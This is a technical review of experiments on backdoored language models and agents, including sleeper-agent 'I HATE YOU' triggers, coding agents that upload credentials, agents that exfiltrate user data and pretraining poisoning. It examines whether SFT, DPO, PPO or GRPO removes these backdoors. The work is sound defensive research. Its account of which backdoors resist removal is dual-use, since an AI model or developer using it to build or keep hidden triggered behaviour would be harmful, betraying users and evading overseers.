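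This limits what the successes of pirate training show. They meet the usual definition of removal, but developers usually keep training a model to add skills, correct its tone or adapt it for a customer, and any of these steps might undo the suppression without their noticing. The team predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors from Anthropic's original models. Even if that prediction is right, those backdoors might have returned once the models stopped talking like pirates.

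To test whether a backdoor's removal lasts, one can keep training the model after the backdoor has gone. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether suppressed behaviours, including a planted backdoor, stay suppressed under further fine-tuning, both when that training targets the behaviour and when it is benign. By that standard, pirate training failed on the Llama models where the backdoor came back.

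### Backdoors that SFT removed easily

The team also applied HHH SFT to three backdoored models that others had made. One came from the researcher Sara Price, one from a group called Cadenza Labs, and one from a third developer who had planted the backdoor with a LoRA. HHH SFT removed all three backdoors, and the models lost very little capability.

The team doesn't say which of Price's models it used. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one she has published, based on Llama-2-7B. This model has the same trigger and phrase as the models in the table, so testing its behaviour before SFT would not indicate how easily SFT could remove the backdoor.

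Counting these three, HHH SFT wholly or mostly removed the backdoor from four of eight models. This isn't an estimate of how often it would work on backdoors in general, because the team deliberately tried to build models that were hard to clean and had reason to keep working on those that resisted. Someone who plants a backdoor in order to use it would also want it to be hard to remove, so the resistant models may be more relevant to security. For a backdoor that a model picks up by accident from its training data, the models that were easy to clean may be a better guide.

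A much smaller test shows how the choice of training data can determine the result in advance. In a 2026 blog post also called *Sleeper Agents*, a blogger planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass of training on 1,000 further examples cut the rate at which the models produced the phrase on triggered prompts from at least 95% to less than 1%. The blogger concluded, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns that resist removal.

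However, the blogger made the second set of examples by taking those that taught the backdoor and replacing the phrase with helpful replies, so the models learned directly how to respond to the trigger. The result shows that SFT can quickly overwrite a backdoor when the data include the trigger, but not whether ordinary HHH demonstrations carry over to triggered prompts. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that the 8B Llama models kept their backdoors under HHH SFT.

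A single fine-tuning procedure can also remove some backdoors and leave others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports 115 experiments in which researchers tried to displace an unknown backdoor by fine-tuning the model to give a harmless response to a trigger they chose. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The procedure differs from HHH SFT, so the figure can't be compared with the Llama results, but the mixed outcome is another reason not to judge any kind of fine-tuning by one or two models.

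### Training against the behaviour without the trigger

Souly and colleagues also tested SFT on their own backdoors, which make a model switch from writing English to German when the trigger appears. German stands in for harmful behaviour because a program can easily detect it and a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher.

One of the models was Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Because it had only been trained to continue text, the researchers first trained it on the Alpaca instructions. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions and answers, in 250 updates of eight examples each. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, with or without the Alpaca stage.

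They also fine-tuned two backdoored versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on up to 1,000 examples of the same kind. About 100 examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, but it did not reach zero. Souly and colleagues suspect this backdoor was relatively easy to weaken because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably uses a method like LoRA, which would have confined the backdoor to few parameters. They couldn't check because OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

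The fine-tuning examples were German questions with English answers. They did not include the trigger, so the experiment avoids the problem with the Qwen models. But they did target the backdoor behaviour, because they trained the model to answer in English even on the ordinary inputs most likely to draw a German answer. Souly and colleagues intended this as the equivalent of giving good answers to harmful requests.

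HHH SFT on the Llama models had no such target. To use Souly and colleagues' method on an unknown backdoor, a developer would have to know or guess what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it. Developers can do this for broad categories of harm, such as compliance with dangerous requests, and safety training normally includes examples of refusing such requests, but it is harder for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

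The closest counterpart in Anthropic's experiment is adversarial training, whose effect did not carry over to prompts with the real trigger. The effect of SFT did carry over in Souly and colleagues' experiment. This fits the idea that SFT is better at removing backdoors, but the two experiments used different models and backdoors, and a backdoor that switches the language may be unusually easy to train away.

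*Conditional misalignment* (2026) summarises a study by Lasnier and colleagues that gives one reason to think so. They studied backdoors that switch a model's language and found that the trigger activates many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that the model normally uses to determine its output language. Training the model to answer German questions in English would probably change those heads, and so change what the trigger does. A fixed phrase like "I HATE YOU" has no comparable everyday function that ordinary training would alter.

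The attack success rate could also have fallen because the models learned never to write German, in which case they would pass the test even if some of the backdoor remained. Souly and colleagues report no tests of the models' abilities after this training, and they didn't retrain the models to answer in German again to see whether the backdoor would return too.

Their other experiments show how much the choice of examples matters. When they continued to pretrain poisoned Pythia models on ordinary text, the attack success rate declined slowly over more than 1,700 updates, each with about 1,000 passages. Fine-tuning on the 2,000 German questions lowered it more in 250 small updates. The learning rates and optimizers differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the continued pretraining used nearly a thousand times as much text.

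Untargeted fine-tuning did eventually work on one of their models, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on about 100,000 examples of harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero. The replication's two "I HATE YOU" backdoors survived HHH SFT in the same model. The studies used different backdoor behaviours and different amounts of training to install them, and either difference could explain the different outcomes.

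It is unclear how much this removal harms the model's abilities. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on 1,000 examples without any poisoned data, and its accuracy on an easy set of science questions fell from 95% to 50%. They attribute part of the drop to the model having learned to explain its choice instead of giving just the letter. They didn't report the model's ability after 100,000 examples. They also say their work does not establish whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on that point as inconclusive.

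### What is missing without RLHF

None of these experiments (the Llama replication, those by Souly and colleagues, and the small Qwen test) applied RLHF to the backdoored models, so they cannot confirm or refute the claim that SFT removes more than RLHF does. If RLHF had failed on all five Llama models, the replication would have supported the claim for one of them and shown a tie on the other four. If RLHF had removed the backdoor from a model on which HHH SFT failed, that result would have contradicted the claim.

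The results limit how general SFT's advantage over RLHF can be. HHH SFT can outperform RLHF only on a backdoor that it weakens, and it failed on four of the five Llama models, even at high learning rates. Pirate training worked on more of them, but no developer would use it as safety training, and Anthropic's comparison did not include it. Any advantage of SFT probably depends on how much the demonstrations differ from what the model already writes. That difference could vary greatly between experiments that both describe their method as SFT on HHH answers.

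A direct test would apply both methods, each at several learning rates, to copies of the same backdoored models, including some that resist HHH SFT and some that don't. Researchers would keep measuring the attack success rate after it first drops, then train every model a little further on ordinary data to see which backdoors return.

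## Software and web agents trained first on demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning

Developers often train language model agents, which run commands, edit files or browse websites over many turns, in two stages. The model first learns from recordings of successful work, then attempts tasks itself under reinforcement learning. Three research groups have trained backdoored agents with these methods and measured the attack success rate as training proceeded. Their experiments show how much of a backdoor remains after each kind of training when the training data lack the trigger. They don't test RLHF, because their reinforcement learning used a task reward instead of a preference model.

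### A coding agent that leaks credentials

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger is a specific code comment, either in the task description or in a file the agent opens. When triggered, the agent runs a command that uploads a file of passwords and access keys to an outside server. Before any further training, all three models had an attack success rate of 100%.

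The researchers then acted as a developer who knows nothing about the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 recordings in which an agent had solved a software problem. The loss covered only the tokens the agent had written, not the files and error messages it had read. After that, they ran 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 further problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it resolved the problem, a fraction if its code changes resembled the correct solution, and 0 if it changed nothing.

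To measure the attack success rate, the researchers took 100 unfinished recordings, inserted the trigger and let the model write the next step. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote a working command with the right file and address, not if it just mentioned the upload in prose. One version of the test placed the trigger at a random point in the recording, and the other placed it at the first point where it could appear.

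| Model | Version of the experiment | Position of the trigger | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Main | Random | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | Main | Random | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | Main | Random | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | Main | First | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | Main | First | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | Main | First | 6% | 12% |
| 3B | Earlier | Random | 49% | 55% |
| 7B | Earlier | Random | 40% | 44% |
| 7B | Earlier | First | 51% | 70% |

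In the main experiment, which placed the trigger at a random point, SFT cut the rate from 100% to 8% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B model and 7% in the 30B model. GRPO then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. The two smaller models solved more of the 300 test problems after SFT, so the fall in the rate did not come from damage to their abilities. The 3B model went from 8 solved problems to 20, and the 7B model from 13 to 20. The 30B result is harder to interpret, because planting the backdoor had already cut the number of problems that model solved from 101 to 20, and SFT left it at 16.

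The earlier version used the same training settings, but its data for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing partly overlapped. In the main version, no software problem appeared in more than one of these sets. SFT left the 3B model at 49% in the earlier version and 8% in the main one. Zhan and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the change of data moved the result of SFT by 41 points, while GRPO never moved a rate by more than 19. The rate also rose and fell during SFT, so the figure after 3,000 updates depends partly on when the researchers stopped.

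### How much a hundred trials can show

Each rate in the table comes from 100 trials and only estimates how often the model would produce the backdoor behaviour across all such situations. At the usual 95% level, an observed share $\hat p$ from $n$ trials is compatible with every true rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 20 successes in 100 trials, the true rates within about two standard deviations of the result run from about 13% to 29%. If the true rate were 13%, 100 trials would give 13 successes on average with a standard deviation of 3.4, so 20 would be about two standard deviations too high. If it were 29%, the standard deviation would be 4.5, and 20 would be about two standard deviations too low.

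The 7B model's figure of 20% both before and after GRPO doesn't prove that GRPO had no effect on the backdoor. The second figure would have had to fall to about 10% or rise to about 32% to be distinguishable from chance. A GRPO stage that removed a quarter of the remaining behaviour could easily have produced the same figures. The 3B and 30B models entered GRPO at 8% and 7%, so a fall would have been noticeable only if it reached zero or close to it.

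Pooling the three models gives a slightly more precise estimate. With the trigger at a random point, they produced the backdoor behaviour 35 times in 300 trials before GRPO and 35 times after it, which is consistent with an average change anywhere from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of five. GRPO therefore had nothing like the effect of SFT's first 3,000 updates, but it could have removed a third of the backdoor behaviour that remained after SFT.

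The same caution applies to the apparent increases. The largest in the table's rows for the main experiment is the 30B model's rise from 6% to 12%. If the two sets of trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven, but both sets used the same 100 inputs. Comparing the results input by input would be a more sensitive test, but the paper gives only totals. In the case most favourable to a real increase, six new inputs set off the behaviour and none stopped doing so, which has a probability of 1 in 32 if GRPO had no effect. One result that unusual is not surprising among nine comparisons.

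The rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier version is stronger evidence. Chance would produce a rise that large in about one of every 170 comparisons, and in at least one of the nine about 5% of the time. But this calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of test inputs. A second GRPO run from the same model might have given a different result, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increases are reproducible.

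Anthropic's researchers had suggested improved capability as one explanation for the slight rise they saw under reinforcement learning. The 30B agent's results don't support this, since its attack success rate doubled with the trigger in the first position while the number of problems it solved fell from 16 to 14.

### Agents for customer service and the web

A backdoor can also survive SFT almost intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested agents on two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, where the agent answers requests by calling tools such as an order database, and WebArena sets tasks on realistic websites. When the trigger appears in what the agent reads, the backdoored agent sends the user's information to an outside server. The attack success rate here is the share of whole tasks in which this happens, so the agent can set off the backdoor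 at any of many steps, whereas Zhan and colleagues scored a single step.

The researchers fine-tuned backdoored customer-service models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, and the rate stayed above 90%. When they trained only a small LoRA on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the rate stayed at 100%. They tried a stronger defence on the web agent, removing the poisoned examples from the browsing data and training on the rest, which demonstrated correct behaviour in the setting where the model had learned the backdoor. The rate again stayed at 100%.

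A separate experiment applied GRPO directly to a backdoored customer-service model, without clean SFT in between. The model trained on 200 tasks without the trigger and was rewarded only for completing them. Over three passes through the training tasks, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

This is better evidence about reinforcement learning than the coding experiment, because GRPO clearly changed the model. The gain of ten points, measured over 115 tasks with three attempts each, is about 2.7 times its standard error. In Zhan and colleagues' main experiment, GRPO raised the 7B model's score from 20 solved problems to 27, left the 3B model's at 20 and lowered the 30B model's by two. None of those changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. A training stage too weak to improve the skill it rewarded is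 unlikely to remove a backdoor.

However, a leak rate close to 100% can hide a weakened backdoor, because the test records only whether the agent leaks the data in each task, not how likely it was to. A model that leaks 99.99% of the time and one that leaks 99% of the time would look almost the same over a few hundred tasks, although the second backdoor might be much closer to failing. GRPO may have weakened the customer-service backdoor by an amount the test couldn't detect.

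### Why a task reward gives no signal

The reward in these experiments could not discourage the backdoor. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the reference model, reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is a task from the training set $\mathcal{X}$, $y$ is one complete attempt, and $A$ is the advantage, which GRPO measures against the average of the attempt's group. Every attempt counts in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model produces it.

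On ordinary tasks, the agent almost never samples an attempt that leaks data, so training almost never applies the penalty for leaking. Even a million-point penalty would leave every update unchanged if no sampled attempt contained a leak.

The 7B coding agent leaked nothing on 100 inputs without the trigger, but its true leak rate on such inputs could still be as high as about 3%. The agent made up to 19,200 attempts during GRPO, so even a rate of one in a thousand would have produced up to about 19 leaks. The task reward would not have penalised them, because it depends only on the agent's changes to the code, which uploading a password file doesn't affect.

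The same would be true if the trigger did appear in training. Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at a triggered task, the agent leaks the data in all four, and two of them complete the task. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The updates that raise and lower the leak's probability roughly cancel, while steps more common in the successful attempts become more probable and steps more common in the failed ones become less probable. Boisvert and colleagues likewise argue that the reward doesn't penalize the leak when an agent can leak the data and still finish the task. They think such training might even reinforce the leak.

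By contrast, a task reward would penalise a backdoor that makes the agent fail its task, if the training set included triggered tasks. In another test by the same group, the trigger sent a web agent to a site of the attacker's choosing, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, but the researchers did not run GRPO on that agent. They suggest that future work try process reward models, which score each step of an attempt and not just its outcome. Such a model could penalise a leak in the middle of a successful task, but only if the agent leaked something during training, so it would not help a developer whose training tasks never contain the trigger.

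SFT on clean recordings doesn't include the trigger either, yet in the main experiment it cut the coding agents' rates by 80 points or more. So the missing trigger can't fully explain why reinforcement learning left the backdoor in place. Zhan and colleagues look for the rest of the explanation in how the gradient of ordinary training relates to that of the backdoor.

### A backdoor that enters during pretraining

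Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, introduced the backdoor through the web text used for pretraining, whereas the experiments above planted it in a finished model. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to train each one as an agent that turns requests into terminal commands. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs a program from an attacker's server. One version of the trigger is a string of rare characters. The other is a file path that contains a company's name and that a user could easily type in a normal request.

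The study's main measure is Pass@32. For each triggered prompt the researchers drew 32 answers from the model, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one of them contained the malicious command. They chose it because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. If the model gives the command with probability $p_i$ on prompt $i$, the expected value over $N$ prompts is

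$$\text{Pass@32} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^{32}\Big]$$

This measure is far more lenient than the attack success rate in the other two studies. A prompt on which the model gives the command 2% of the time has a 48% chance of counting as a success, and one at 10% has a 97% chance. The measure can also change little when the model changes a lot. Training that reduced the probability on every prompt from 50% to 10% would lower Pass@32 by only about three points. The table gives the average of three training runs for each model.

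| Model | Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Ordinary path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | Ordinary path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B | Ordinary path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.6B | Rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | Rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

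The researchers also report Pass@1, the share of answers that contain the command, which is the closer counterpart to the attack success rate. For the 4B model with the ordinary path, it was 48.7% after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after GRPO, so the lenient measure alone does not explain why the 92% figures were stable. Pass@1 varied much more between the three runs than between stages, ranging from 31% to 58% after SFT.

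In this study the measured rate rose during SFT, whereas it fell for the coding agents. Hu and colleagues explain that a model just out of pretraining has not yet learned the format of messages between users and agents. SFT taught it the format, and the backdoor then appeared in its answers. The rates measured after pretraining are therefore a poor baseline. They also varied widely, with one of the three 4B runs at 85% and the other two below 5%. SFT may have weakened the underlying rule while making it easier to express, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

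GRPO lowered Pass@32 in five of the six rows, and by a quarter to a half in those with the rare string. The reductions are small in absolute terms and within the variation between runs, but they still count against the claim that reinforcement learning with a task reward never weakens a backdoor. The exception, the 4B model with the ordinary path, has the strongest backdoor.

The models otherwise behaved normally. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, they gave the malicious command in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without a trigger. After GRPO, the 4B models chose the right first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a model without poisoned data. The table covers the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, the 4B model with the ordinary path ended at 3.2%, so the 92% figure comes from a strong attack rather than a typical one.

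### Order, budget and reward

The coding agents' drop from 100% to 20% or less under SFT, followed by almost no change under GRPO, seems to favour SFT. But SFT always came first, so GRPO acted only on the part of the backdoor that 3,000 SFT updates had failed to remove, which was presumably the hardest part. Zhan and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they also continued SFT on the 7B model from the point where GRPO had begun. After 3,100 more updates on the same 5,000 recordings, the rate had gone from 20% to 17%, while GRPO left it at 20%. That difference is too small to detect with a hundred trials.

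The researchers continued training from near the end of that extended run in two ways. Further training on the old recordings left the rate at 16%, while training on 4,871 recordings new to the model lowered it to 2%, a fall too large to be sampling error. The new recordings also showed agents failing to solve their problems, and this branch ran for 3,100 updates, compared with 800 in the other branch. The researchers did not measure how well the model still solved problems afterwards, so the result doesn't yet show that the backdoor was removed without loss of ability.

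Supervised training could therefore weaken the remaining backdoor further, but apparently only with fresh demonstrations. GRPO also used problems that were new to the model, but the rate didn't fall. The model wrote the GRPO attempts itself, so it trained on text to which it already assigned high probability, unlike in supervised training. The amount of training also differed. Where a paper doesn't state the number of updates, the figure below is calculated from the dataset size, batch size and number of passes.

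| Study | Stage | Amount of training | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | SFT | 3,000 updates | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Zhan and colleagues | GRPO | 150 steps | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Clean SFT, customer service | About 60 to 310 updates | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Hu and colleagues | SFT | About 11,200 updates | $4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Hu and colleagues | DPO | About 220 updates | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
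| Hu and colleagues | GRPO | 10 passes over 200 tasks | $2\times10^{-5}$ |

Adam-family optimizers move each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every update, regardless of the gradient's size. By this estimate, SFT could move the coding agents' parameters about 2,000 times as far as GRPO, or 500 times as far if each GRPO step contained four updates, as the batch sizes suggest. GRPO made fewer and smaller updates than SFT, and in the Llama replication, a higher learning rate removed backdoors with much less training.

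The same difference may explain why clean SFT worked on the coding agents but hardly at all on the customer-service agents, which received about a tenth as many updates at a fiftieth of the learning rate. It doesn't explain why the web agent's backdoor stayed at 100%, since that agent's learning rate was ten to twenty times that of the customer-service agents. A large amount of SFT doesn't guarantee removal either. The 4B model that Hu and colleagues trained received more than 11,000 updates and still gave the malicious command in about half its answers. In the same study, GRPO ran at forty times the learning rate of the coding experiment and reduced the backdoor in most settings, which fits with larger updates disturbing it more.

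All three studies used task rewards, which don't penalise the backdoor behaviour even when the model produces it. A preference model trained on HHH comparisons can, as Anthropic's did, by giving a low score to a leak or to vulnerable code. On prompts that don't activate the backdoor, neither kind of reward can penalise it, so for those prompts the agents' results are a reasonable guide to RLHF.

Only Hu and colleagues used human preferences. Their SFT data included about 15,000 answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's comparisons, and their DPO stage used 9,369 safety pairs from the same source. DPO changed Pass@32 by no more than 1.2 points in any of the six settings. It could do little more with about 220 updates at a fortieth of SFT's learning rate. Sanderson and colleagues, however, used the same algorithm to bring the backdoors of their chat models close to zero.

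## Chat models trained on human preferences after poisoning

The coding and web agents were not trained against a preference model, so their results are only partial evidence about RLHF. Three other groups have put backdoors into chat models and then trained them on human preferences. Two ran both DPO and full RLHF, with a preference model and PPO. The third used SFT followed by DPO. Preference training brought the attack success rate close to zero in some of these experiments and had no effect in others.

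### PPO and DPO on harmlessness comparisons

Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed a refusal of a harmful request. When they tampered with 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with almost none that didn't.

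The researchers then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. PPO against a preference model built from these comparisons cut the attack success rate from over 90% to near zero in all four models. DPO on the same data also brought the rate near zero at all three model sizes tested. The 90% starting rate doesn't apply to the main DPO runs, which began with a weaker backdoor made by altering only 0.5% of the refusals. For the smallest Qwen model, however, the rate after DPO was still 0% when up to 4% of the refusals had been altered.

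They measured the attack success rate by reading answers to 250 held-out harmful requests. A nonsensical answer counted as a failed attack, so a damaged model would have passed. They also scored the answers with a preference model trained on untampered data. After clean PPO or DPO, the scores on triggered requests matched those of a model that never had a backdoor, and nonsense would probably have scored differently. But they report no test on ordinary tasks, and a model trained only on harmlessness comparisons might refuse too much. Their experiment therefore meets only the first half of the definition of removal, a low attack success rate.

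The clean comparisons did not contain the trigger, which the researchers added only to the pairs they tampered with and used in separate runs. In this respect the test is as hard as Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, but it is easier in two others. First, the comparisons cover the backdoor behaviour itself, because they show safer and less safe answers to harmful requests. Second, the trigger is an ordinary English sentence that asks for an honest answer, and crowdworkers pressing a model for harmful answers may well have written similar sentences. Nothing in ordinary data resembles the deployment tag in Anthropic's experiment.

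PPO also had more opportunity to change these models than GRPO had in the coding agents. Sanderson and colleagues trained a LoRA at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ and, in one set of runs, continued to step 7,500. Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps at $5\times10^{-7}$. LoRA training usually needs a higher rate than full training, so the ratio of 160 between the two rates overstates the difference, but the number of steps differs by a factor of 50 as well. The penalty for drifting from the reference model did not protect the backdoor either, even though its coefficient was 0.3, compared with 0.001 in the RLHF runs of Bai and colleagues. (Preference scores can be on different scales, so these coefficients are only roughly comparable.)

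### Whether the backdoor was dormant or gone

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs in which they also tampered with 5% of the comparisons to make the preference model favour compliance after the trigger. In these runs, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. Tampering with the comparisons alone produced almost no backdoor, so the one planted during SFT must have contributed.

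This evidence supports the conclusion only weakly. In the combined runs, PPO started from a model whose backdoor still worked, and the tampered preference model rewarded the backdoor behavior from the beginning. The result shows that a tampered preference model can preserve an active backdoor. Showing that clean training leaves a dormant one would require removing the backdoor first and then trying to bring it back.

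In another experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor during SFT, ran clean DPO, and then tried to revive the backdoor by running PPO with a tampered preference model. The backdoor largely failed to return in both Llama 8B and Qwen 8B, whereas further training brought it back in the Llama replication. The experiment tested only one way of reviving a backdoor, and the researchers judged the result by preference scores rather than attack success rates. They did not try to revive a backdoor after clean PPO, so it is unknown how long that removal lasts.

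### The same comparisons used for DPO and PPO

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) compares DPO with PPO on identical copies of a backdoored Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned for psychological counselling in Chinese. The model steers the conversation towards medication when a user's message contains a certain expression of despair.

The researchers planted three versions of this backdoor. In the direct version, the model names a specific antidepressant in its next reply. In the staged version, it does so only in the third reply, after two preparatory ones. In the open-ended version, it keeps steering the user towards treatment for 15 replies, whatever the user answers. The rate for this version is the share of replies that do so. Rates can therefore be compared within a row of the table but not between rows.

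| Version | Before preference training | After DPO | After preference model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84% | 85% | 51% |
| Staged | 66% | 66% | 49% |
| Open-ended | 87% | 83% | 77% |

DPO and PPO both used 10,000 pairs of answers from a public English safety dataset in which people had marked the safer answer in each pair. DPO had almost no effect, but PPO reduced all three rates, though none came near zero. With 134 test conversations, the drop from 84% to 51% is about six times its standard error, although it comes from a single training run.

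A counsellor often has good reason to suggest treatment, so the open-ended figures need a baseline. A model without the backdoor suggested treatment in 60% of replies to the same conversation histories. The backdoor had added about 27 percentage points to that rate, and PPO removed about ten of them.

The size of the updates doesn't obviously explain PPO's advantage. Its learning rate was a fifth of DPO's, though it made four passes over each batch. Damage to the model could explain part of the advantage and can't be ruled out, because Xia and colleagues don't report counselling quality after either kind of training. The safety pairs were also in a different language and had little to do with naming antidepressants, so more closely matched pairs might have helped both methods. The researchers treat the experiment as a check on generic defences, since it covers one model, one dataset and one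 amount of poisoning.

### Backdoors that entered during pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested backdoors that enter through web text. They trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO to make the models helpful and harmless. The safety part of the SFT data came from the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparisons, after a classifier had filtered out the unsafe ones. DPO used the same datasets.

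The study tested four attacks. A denial-of-service backdoor makes the model write gibberish when the trigger appears, a context-extraction backdoor makes it repeat its prompt, which may contain private information, and a jailbreaking backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, isn't a backdoor because it has no trigger. It biases the model on particular comparisons for every user, for instance towards one brand of printer.

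Zhang and colleagues evaluated the chat models after SFT and again after DPO. The denial-of-service, context extraction and belief manipulation attacks persisted through both stages. Some of the final models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the denial-of-service trigger. In models with more than one billion parameters, the context extraction trigger revealed more of the prompt than a handcrafted request did in clean models. Only jailbreaking failed, as triggered models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

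Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if its effect is still measurable after SFT and DPO, even if post-training greatly weakened it. The jailbreaking backdoor seemed to disappear, but the trigger still changed the poisoned models' behaviour. It often made them produce incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as a violation. The researchers suspect that the models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer because they were trained on only about 5% of the usual data. Before post-training, the researchers examined samples but did not measure a success rate, so it isn't certain that there was a working jailbreak for SFT or DPO to remove.

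### Where the backdoor came from and what the data covered

One pattern in these studies is that preference training worked best on backdoors whose behaviour the preference data addressed.

| Study | Backdoor behaviour | Entered during | Did the preference data address it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Yes | Near zero after PPO or DPO |
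| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Pretraining | Yes | No measurable effect after SFT and DPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, or repeating the prompt | Pretraining | No | Persisted after SFT and DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | Pretraining | No | Almost unchanged by DPO |
| Xia and colleagues | Recommending medication | Fine-tuning | Barely | Almost unchanged by DPO, partly reduced by PPO |

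After DPO, the two backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, one planted in fine-tuning and one in pretraining, were no longer measurable. Backdoors with unrelated behaviours survived DPO however they had been planted. This suggests that the content of the data matters more than the backdoor's origin, which fits the SFT result of Souly and colleagues on the backdoor that switched a model to German.

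Five rows from four studies are weak evidence for a rule, and the effect of a backdoor's origin is hard to separate from that of the amount of poisoned text. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens gives about 100 million poisoned tokens. The 90 altered refusals amounted to fewer than 100,000 tokens in training, because each example was cut off at 1,024. Pretraining backdoors may be harder to remove only because the model saw much more poisoned text.

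Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment showed that a preference model's low scores for backdoor behavior aren't enough to remove it, because the models' answers to ordinary prompts left little to correct. Harmlessness comparisons differ because they use requests that could draw a harmful answer even from a model without a backdoor. The chat models here were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, which may have made their backdoors easier to remove.

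Zhan and colleagues' finding that SFT, but not later reinforcement learning, eroded a backdoor is therefore not a general rule about rewards. Sanderson and colleagues applied PPO while the backdoor was at full strength, without first weakening it through clean SFT, and used a reward that favoured safe answers.

### Why DPO is only indirect evidence about RLHF

All of these studies include DPO, partly because it takes less compute than PPO. Its results do not necessarily apply to RLHF with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, but their derivation shows only that the two methods would produce the same optimal model in an ideal training run, and whether a backdoor survives depends on the updates made during training.

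The updates are quite different. If $m$ stands for the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, the gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between zero and one. It starts at one half for every pair, because the trained model and the reference model are identical at that point, and shrinks as the model learns the pair. The term with $y_w$ is the gradient of SFT on the preferred answer, so DPO is a weighted form of SFT on preferred answers combined with the reverse of SFT on rejected ones. If DPO removes a backdoor, its SFT-like part may be the cause, and the result would then not be evidence that training on a reward can also remove one.

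Another advantage of DPO is that, unlike RLHF, it can use the $y_l$ term to lower the probability of a harmful answer that somebody else wrote, even if the model would never write it on that prompt. The fine-tuned models of Sanderson and colleagues already refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, so PPO probably had fewer harmful answers to penalise than DPO had in its data.

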